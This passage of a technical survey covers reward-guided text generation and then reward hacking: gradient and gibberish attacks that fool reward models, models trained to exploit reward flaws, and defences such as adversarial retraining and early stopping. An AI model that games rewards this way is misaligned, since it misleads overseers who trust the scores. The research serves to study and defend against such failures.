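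At first, the final vectors often did not correspond clearly to a single word, another instance of the relaxation gap. Training the network to predict x₀ directly at every noise level reduced this problem, as did an optional "clamping" step during generation, which moved each prediction to the nearest word embedding before the next round of noise.

To control the text, Diffusion-LM makes three gradient updates after each denoising step to increase

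$$\lambda\log p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)+\log p(c\mid x_{t-1})$$

where c is the requirement, such as a particular sentence structure. The second term comes from a classifier. The first is a Gaussian centred on the denoiser's own proposal μ, with variance σ², so at the optimum

$$x_{t-1}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\nabla\log p(c\mid x_{t-1})$$

A larger λ keeps the vectors closer to what the model would have produced without guidance. Image generators usually omit this term, but the developers found it essential for fluent text. Their classifier was also trained on noisy vectors like those it had to score, unlike a reward model trained on ordinary text.

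The developers tested six kinds of control, and the table covers the first five, with 200 targets each. Figures are success rates in percent, except those for sentence structure, which are F1 scores for agreement with the requested parse tree. The last column shows results for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned separately for each task.

| Requirement | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
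| Mention a given fact | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Follow a sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Match a full sentence structure | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Put a given type of phrase at a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Have a given length | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Diffusion-LM did best, relative to FUDGE, where the requirement concerned the whole sentence. FUDGE writes from left to right, and one early mistake can make the target structure unreachable. Diffusion-LM can adjust the rest. In one example it wrote a phrase one word too long, then dropped a conjunction so that the later phrases still fell in the right places. (Length needed no classifier or gradient, because Diffusion-LM can fix the length in advance.)

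Separate requirements can also be combined by adding their gradients. When the text had to mention a fact and match a sentence structure, Diffusion-LM scored 69.8 and 74.8 on the two requirements, compared with 61.7 and 15.4 for FUDGE. But Diffusion-LM's text was less fluent than FUDGE's in that test, and less fluent than the fine-tuned model's with beam search on all five single-requirement tasks.

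The sixth task was to fill the gap in a story, as DeLorean and COLD had done. Diffusion-LM scored 7.1 BLEU, against 1.6 for DeLorean and 1.8 for COLD. These scores are weak evidence about gradients, because Diffusion-LM used none on this task and had trained on 98,000 short stories, while DeLorean and COLD used general-purpose models. Diffusion-LM's output was the sample most similar to its other samples. A left-to-right model trained on the same stories did about as well, with 6.7 BLEU and a human rating of 0.39, against 0.37 for Diffusion-LM.

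Diffusion-LM was easier to control than a left-to-right model but modelled language less well. Its loss on the restaurant reviews was 2.28, compared with 1.77 for an equivalent left-to-right transformer. Ordinary decoding was seven times slower than the transformer's, even with 200 steps instead of 2,000. Controlled decoding was 1.5 times slower than FUDGE but 60 times faster than PPLM.

### Averaged embeddings or real tokens

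Replacing Diffusion-LM's specially trained classifier with an ordinary reward model again requires choosing what input to give it. In *TESS 2*, Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) converted Mistral-7B into a continuous diffusion model that operates on logits. They gave the reward model averaged embeddings and added the reward gradient to the logits at each step. This raised the model's score by 3 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions graded by a language model. Much stronger guidance produced mostly dashes, which still earned high rewards.

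In *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues (2025) instead fed the scorer discrete tokens and used the straight-through estimator for the gradient. Their method, APS, was mainly for images, but they also applied it to Dream-7B, a masked diffusion language model. The score from a separate judge rose from 3.75 to 4.58, though the test used only 20 questions.

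In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) argue that two known problems, unreliable rewards for averaged inputs and mismatched gradients for real tokens, get worse as the token distribution spreads out.

Their method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs. At each masked position it samples a token from the distribution p, with embedding e_hard, and computes the average e_soft. The reward model receives

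$$e=e_{\text{soft}}+\text{StopGrad}\big(w\,(e_{\text{hard}}-e_{\text{soft}})\big),\qquad w=\frac{H(p)}{\ln V}$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the distribution and ln V is the highest value it can have. The weight w runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when every token is equally probable. Setting w to 0 everywhere gives the averaged method, and setting it to 1 gives APS.

In the example with *bad*, *fine* and *good* at −1, 0 and 1, suppose the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The average is 0.85 and w is 0.36. If the sampled token is *good*, the reward model receives 0.90. With equal probabilities, w is 1 and the reward model receives the sampled token itself.

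The weights are much lower with a real vocabulary, where the maximum entropy is about 11. A position split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so its weight is only 0.06. The reward model then receives almost exactly the midpoint between two words, the kind of input that caused the relaxation gap in the original example. The weight reaches one half only when the entropy is as high as that of an even split across a few hundred tokens.

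Tejaswi and colleagues say that EntRGi improves on APS at every level of entropy. Their derivation shows that it reduces the mismatch in the gradient, but by accepting inputs further from real tokens. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on an assumption that the reward model behaves well near real tokens, so it has to be tested experimentally. One experiment supports the direction of the weighting. Reversing the weights, so that uncertain positions received averages, lowered the average reward on one benchmark from 2.20 to 1.79, about the same as with APS.

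### Rewards and the external judge

The main tests used Dream-7B with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. The prompts came from Reward-Bench-2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which cover abilities such as factual accuracy, safety and following precise instructions. Each method generated four responses of up to 128 tokens per prompt, and a separate 72-billion-parameter model, LMUnit, scored them from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the highest reward among the four responses, the average reward and the LMUnit score, at a sampling temperature of 0.7.

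| Method | Reward-Bench-2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no gradient | 2.99 / 1.38 / 4.15 | 1.65 / −0.84 / 3.91 | 5.11 / 2.98 / 4.02 |
| Averaged embeddings | 3.95 / 2.23 / 4.22 | 2.30 / 0.13 / 3.97 | 5.45 / 3.29 / 4.02 |
| APS | 3.62 / 1.80 / 4.22 | 1.87 / −0.63 / 3.93 | 5.11 / 2.66 / 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 / 2.20 / 4.25 | 2.44 / 0.02 / 3.98 | 5.70 / 3.41 / 4.04 |

EntRGi clearly raised the reward over best-of-4. Its 0.92 gain on Reward-Bench-2 corresponds to a predicted 72% chance of winning a comparison. The judge's scores improved much less, by 0.02 to 0.10 points. The reward model, judge and Dream-7B all derive from the Qwen family, so the judge may share some of the reward model's preferences.

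The advantage over plain averaging is even smaller. Averaged embeddings gave higher mean rewards on two of the three suites, and the judge's scores differed by 0.01 to 0.03, about the size of the standard errors. At this temperature, averaging also beat APS on every reward measure, which is surprising because averaged inputs have often caused problems elsewhere. One possible reason is that the sampler fills the most certain positions first, where the average is already close to a real token.

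EntRGi's lead over best-of-4 on Reward-Bench-2 grew at a temperature of 0.1, where EntRGi scored 3.07 and best-of-4 scored 0.18. This mostly reflects a poor setting for the baseline, since four samples drawn at that temperature are nearly identical and leave little to choose from. Increasing the temperature to 0.7 raised best-of-4's score to 2.99.

Results also depended on the reward model. With a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, EntRGi raised the best reward on RM-Bench from 4.09 to 4.49, but the judge scored best-of-4 slightly higher, at 4.01 against 3.98. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge scored EntRGi higher on all three suites.

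Tejaswi and colleagues used three gradient updates per denoising step and report that the judge's score "collapses" beyond four, but their published numbers show a milder effect. Averaged over the three reward models, a fifth update lowered the judge's score by 0.09 on RM-Bench and raised it slightly on Reward-Bench-2. The clearest sign of over-optimisation is on JudgeBench, where a fourth update raised the average best reward but lowered the judge's score by 0.06.

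EntRGi also works when the vocabularies of the language model and the reward model only partly match, a case that ∇-Reasoner excludes. Tokens missing from the reward model's vocabulary get an embedding of zero and therefore no gradient. With LLaDA-8B, whose vocabulary overlaps the reward models' by about half, EntRGi still earned higher rewards than best-of-4 on all three suites.

### What the gradients cost

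If each denoising step produces one token and includes three updates, a 128-token response needs 384 forward and backward passes through the reward model, while best-of-N scores each finished response once.

Tejaswi and colleagues measured speed on 32 prompts. Best-of-4 processed 0.31 samples per second, and EntRGi with three updates processed 0.14 with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. In the table above, EntRGi therefore used about twice as much time as best-of-4, the gradient-free method. Best-of-8 would probably have been the fairer baseline, since going from two samples to four almost halved the speed of best-of-N. The claim that EntRGi adds no overhead is true only in comparison with APS.

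With a single gradient update, EntRGi ran at about the same speed as best-of-4 and had a higher average reward with both reward models. Its best reward was slightly higher with the larger model (2.64 against 2.49) but slightly lower with the 0.6-billion-parameter one (1.77 against 1.89).

Reward guidance can be used in training, so that the computation is done once and benefits many later uses. Tejaswi and colleagues trained diffusion models on the models' own reward-guided responses, and these scored up to 0.90 reward points higher than models trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method for the same number of steps. But backpropagating through the reward model made each step slower, and training took less time in only one of four set-ups.

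### Guidance without derivatives

*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) guides diffusion using only reward values. Its method, SVDD, targets the same optimum as SEA, namely the model's own distribution multiplied by exp(αr).

The difficulty is that a reward usually exists only for a finished text, as *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out. SVDD therefore gives each unfinished state a value that looks ahead to the rewards it may lead to:

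$$v(x_t)=\frac1\alpha\,\ln\,\mathbb E\big[\exp(\alpha\,r(x_0))\mid x_t\big]$$

If the sampler reweights each denoising step by exp(αv), the intermediate values cancel over the whole run, and the final text is weighted by exactly exp(αr). In practice, SVDD draws several candidates for the next state, typically 5 to 20, and picks one with probability proportional to exp(αv). In most of the experiments, it instead took the candidate with the highest value.

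Suppose one candidate always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. At α = 1 their values are 1 and 1.43, so SVDD should choose the second 61% of the time. The exact values are usually unknown, so SVDD estimates them. One version trains a network to predict the average final reward, which is 1 for both candidates. The other applies the reward function to the model's current prediction of the finished output and needs no training.

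This second version is awkward for masked text because the model predicts a distribution over tokens for each masked position. A program checker can't run on distributions, so the sampler would first have to draw a complete text from them.

Li and colleagues tested SVDD on images, molecules, DNA and RNA, but not on language. The DNA and RNA tests are the closest to text because they used masked diffusion. In the DNA test, which rewarded predicted gene-regulating activity, the median was 5.35 for SVDD, 3.78 for gradient guidance and 1.81 for best-of-N with about the same computing time. In the RNA test, the medians were 1.21, 0.43 and 0.91, respectively. Gradient guidance can therefore do worse than a search that tests real candidates, even when a usable gradient is available.

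Rout and colleagues found the reverse when reconstructing faces from low-resolution images, where APS reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.5 decibels and SVDD reached 12.1. The two results are compatible because DNA has only four letters, so ten candidates cover many of the useful changes at a position. In a reconstruction, many image tokens must be right together, and random candidates rarely improve all of them.

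Gradients are more useful for text than for DNA because text has a far larger vocabulary, and so more possible changes to evaluate. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) presents derivative-based guidance as a way to avoid evaluating them all, which is also the purpose of HotFlip's gradient estimates.

SVDD avoids the backward pass, but it needs a prediction from the diffusion model for each candidate. With ten candidates, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, it would need roughly four to five times as much arithmetic per step as EntRGi with three updates. Li and colleagues note that running the candidates in parallel saves time but multiplies memory use.

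Derivative-free guidance is the natural choice when the reward comes from a simulator, a program's tests or a service that returns only a number. It also suits reward models that are easy to fool, since every candidate comes from the unmodified language model and the output stays close to what that model would write. Gradients make more sense when the reward model's weights are available, its vocabulary mostly matches the language model's, and good responses are too rare for a handful of candidates to include one. It is still unclear which approach is better for ordinary chat responses, because Tejaswi and colleagues compared EntRGi with best-of-N but not with SVDD.

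Li and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using gradient guidance to propose better candidates and the estimated values to choose among them. ∇-Reasoner and GGRO split proposal and selection in a similar way.

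## When a higher score is not better text, 2022–2026

Attacks on text classifiers and methods that refine responses use almost the same update. Both hold a text as logits z and repeat

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\Big(w\,s(z)+\lambda\log\pi(z)-c(z)\Big)$$

where s is the score to raise, log π is the language model's log-probability and c is any further penalty. SEA also adds noise. The table compares the refinement methods with GBDA, the attack by Guo and colleagues.

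| | Attack on a classifier (GBDA) | Refinement of a response (SEA, ∇-Reasoner) |
|---|---|---|
| Score followed | A classifier's preference for a wrong label | A reward model's rating |
| Text that changes | The text to classify | The response, with the prompt fixed |
| What the penalties discourage | Improbable text and changes of meaning | Improbable text |
| Success | The classifier errs and a reader would keep the old label | A reader would find the response better |
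| Usual check | The classifier's label and a separate similarity model | Correct answers, or a separate classifier or judge |

Refining a language model's response to raise its reward score means optimising the reward model's input to change its output, as an adversarial attack does. The new text is a better answer if the reward model rates it correctly and an adversarial example if it doesn't, and nothing in the update distinguishes the two cases.

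An attacker starts with text whose correct label is known and tries to keep that label correct by preserving the meaning. Reward-guided refinement is supposed to change how good the response is, so it has no such label to preserve.

### How a gradient can follow errors

Suppose the reward is r = q + b, where q is true quality and b is the reward model's error, and treat both as smooth functions of the soft tokens. A small step of size η along the reward gradient changes true quality by

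$$\eta\,\big(\lVert\nabla q\rVert^2+\nabla q\cdot\nabla b\big)$$

If the error gradient is perpendicular to the quality gradient and three times as long, only 10% of the gain in reward comes from better quality. If the two gradients are sufficiently opposed, quality falls while the reward rises.

A reward model can rank ordinary responses well and still have errors that change steeply in some direction, because its training data contain few texts that would reveal them. Gradient steps move directly towards these errors, whereas best-of-N sampling reaches them only if the language model happens to generate a text that triggers them.

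### Over-optimisation with a known true reward

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where true quality stops improving. Measuring it with human judges would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained and validated proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

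The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000.

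Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the proxies were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed and equal in variance, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, on average by half as much.

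Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the expected improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K limit applies because a distribution close to the original can't put much weight on rare, excellent responses. The M limit applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the formula is a simplification.

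Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √ln M, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. The theory implies that the divergence budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

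Both studies optimised by sampling or reinforcement learning, without differentiating the reward model. Their curves therefore don't show how many gradient steps SEA or ∇-Reasoner can safely take.

### Soft tokens against reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used soft tokens to attack process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. They took flawed solutions to problems from the AIME mathematics competition, added one or more soft tokens, and adjusted these by gradient ascent to raise the average reward. A single unrestricted vector substantially raised the smallest model's reward.

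To obtain real tokens, the method represented each one as a distribution over the vocabulary and penalised the distribution's entropy. Increasing the penalty during the run pushed each distribution towards one token. The objective had no fluency term, so this was a worst-case test.

With 100 tokens, the reward from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.237 to 0.954 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tokens raised it from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems from the following year. The tokens were typically connecting words, such as "Therefore", or formatting marks, which add nothing to a proof. The reward from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and the reward from a Qwen model fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

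Reinforcement learning appears to have exposed a weakness in the Qwen model that Tiwari and colleagues' gradient search missed. They conclude from the search that Qwen resists optimisation entirely, but when they then trained a language model on Qwen's rewards, it learned to write very little, which avoided errors by leaving out substance. Training on Skywork's rewards produced elaborate but flawed reasoning. Rewards passed 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

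### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A search restricted to real tokens can still produce nonsense. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to write responses, replaced every token according to a fixed random permutation of the vocabulary, and trained the model on the reward for the scrambled text. The attack needs the reward model's scores but not its gradients.

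The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On average, random tokens scored −3.42, answers from GPT-5 scored 17.48 and the optimised gibberish scored 43.78. All 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One response to a request for a story about a girl and her dog repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule".

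The reward model gave random tokens a low score, which means it penalises most nonsense, but optimisation found nonsense that it scores highly. In a second version of the attack, which reinterprets one model's token numbers with another's vocabulary, the effect also depended on response length. Cutting responses from 2,048 to 1,792 tokens reduced the average reward from above 30 to about 7.

### Readable failures

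Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for bad responses without scrambling the text. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to maximise

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\qquad\text{while } R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is another reward model, and T(x) is the average reward of ordinary responses to the prompt. With λ around 10, the search favours responses that score above average under R₁ and very poorly under R₂.

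An attack succeeds if R₁ scores the new response higher than an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one. The last column shows the result of training on R₁ for three times the length of time that gives the best performance.

| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Long training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
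| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The reward models had different weaknesses. The Skywork model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model gave high scores to text without punctuation. In a parallel test with a gold reward model, long training mostly produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Terrible responses with high rewards therefore exist, but an optimiser that isn't designed to find them may reach them only occasionally.

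Some weaknesses in reward models appear without any search. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one that exploits a known flaw. The models' average rates of preferring the good response ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. When the flawed response had its hedges removed, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B preferred the good response only 21% of the time and FsfairX 40%, both worse than guessing.

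These appear to be the reward models that Yuan and colleagues used for SEA. Their main experiments used GRM, and switching to FsfairX raised the share of harmful responses on AdvBench from 5.6% to 10.6%. The loss is modest, but AdvBench doesn't measure whether SEA raised its reward score by deleting a justified "probably".

### Training reward models on their failures

Adv-RM also uses its attacks as training data. It pairs about 1,000 adversarial responses with above-average ordinary ones, labels the ordinary ones as better and retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary reward models.

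The peak performance of those language models improved only slightly in the test with a gold reward model. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. The procedure tripled the compute used for training, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Adv-RM can also miss any bad response that both reward models score highly.

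Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, find failures by steering generation one token at a time. To produce a bad response with a high reward, a language model trained on reversed preferences proposes its k most probable next tokens, and the method, REFORM, picks the one that maximises

$$r(x,y_{\le i})+\alpha\log\pi^-(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

A similar search looks for good responses with low rewards. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that the responses really were good or bad, and perplexity under GPT-2 measured their readability.

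REFORM was better than simpler methods at finding failures among good responses, but had no clear advantage among bad responses, which matter more for over-optimisation. Retraining on the corrected examples made the reward models more robust, on average, to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelled harmful words. Pathmanathan and Huang recommend combining REFORM with other defences.

Neither team attacked its retrained models with soft tokens, so it is unclear whether those models have fewer errors that SEA or ∇-Reasoner could exploit.

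### SEA's test of reward hacking

Yuan and colleagues tested whether SEA exploits errors in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Three language models not used in the optimisation judged the responses. The last column gives the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Method | Win rate, GPT-4o | Win rate, Qwen-Max | Win rate, DeepSeek-R1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 70.7% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 1.20 |
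| Best-of-64 | 73.0% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 3.17 |
| Best-of-128 | 74.6% | 71.0% | 75.8% | 3.86 |
| Best-of-256 | 74.8% | 71.2% | 75.6% | 4.55 |
| SEA | 90.5% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 3.91 |

All three judges preferred SEA by a wide margin, so its higher rewards were not just an artefact of one reward model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is no worse with SEA than with best-of-N.

The divergence column gives little support for that conclusion. The best-of-N values come from the standard best-of-N formula, which does not apply to SEA, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they obtained SEA's 3.91. In another of their experiments, a response to a harmful request diverged from its starting point by about 5 at most token positions, which adds up to roughly 245 over its 49 positions. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. Gao and colleagues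 also warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

The test also has only one setting for SEA, but detecting over-optimisation would take win rates at several step counts, such as 10, 50 and 200. Even best-of-256 shows no clear decline, which suggests that the test did not optimise against the reward model strongly enough to distinguish a robust method from a fragile one. The paper doesn't identify the responses that each method had to beat, either. Lin and Zhang later found that SEA made Instruct models less helpful, which is another reason not to generalise from these win rates.

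### Likelihood penalties and real tokens

The language model's log-probability is the main safeguard in both refinement methods, and how much it protects depends on its weight relative to the reward. At SEA's setting of α = 10, an extra point of reward compensates for a fall of 10 in log-probability. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers, which would compensate for a fall of 263. If the gibberish's 2,048 tokens were as improbable as random ones, the fall would be about 24,000. Reward scales vary between models and repetition makes text more predictable, but the log-probability penalty would almost certainly exclude such text.

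A likelihood penalty protects well against nonsense but poorly against fluent, overconfident answers. For example, deleting a hedge might lower the log-probability by 2, so the deletion would improve the combined score if it raised the reward by more than 0.2.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty from SEA, the average reward on AdvBench fell from −5.61 to −6.46. If the penalty had mainly been limiting reward hacking, removing it should have raised the reward. The penalty seems instead to have helped the optimiser find text that still scored well after discretisation.

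Projection to real tokens helps with failures like MuCoLa's garbled solutions, but not with Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, in which every token was real.

### Acceptance tests and early stopping

The acceptance test in Wang and colleagues' ∇-Reasoner uses the same reward model as the gradient, so it can't detect that model's errors. If a change lowers true quality by 1 and raises the model's error by 2, the reward rises by 1 and the change is kept. The test does reject updates that seemed to improve the soft sequence but led to lower-scoring text. A second, separately trained reward model could also help detect errors that the two models don't share.

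Early stopping limits how far any error can grow. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. It introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the setting where true reward peaks.

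The proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so finding the peak requires some measure of true quality. For EntRGi, the diffusion method, scores from an external judge suggested a limit of about three updates per step. This limit is an average across prompts, so it can be too late for some and too early for others.

Another approach is to distrust unfamiliar responses rather than limit the search. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as N increased, but kept improving when a pessimistic correction was added to the selection.

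### Several reward models and independent judges

Using several reward models helps when their errors differ. Adv-RM's attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly to other reward models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. Optimising against all of them at once would therefore leave fewer errors to exploit.

Disagreement between reward models is a less reliable warning for ordinary text than for adversarial text. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data in different orders. The models' disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality among adversarial responses, but only −0.05 among normal ones. Penalising disagreement can therefore exclude extreme failures, but it adds mostly noise to the choice between two reasonable answers. With soft tokens, each additional model also needs its own backward pass and a compatible vocabulary.

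An independent judge can reveal over-optimisation that the reward score doesn't show, unless it makes the same errors as the reward model, as EntRGi's judge may have done. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks against Llama-Nemotron 70B, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Part of the difference may arise because a model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. But Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fooled the model judges.

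Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because they have known answers. In Tiwari and colleagues' training runs, the process reward models gave near-perfect scores, but checking against the answer key revealed the failure.
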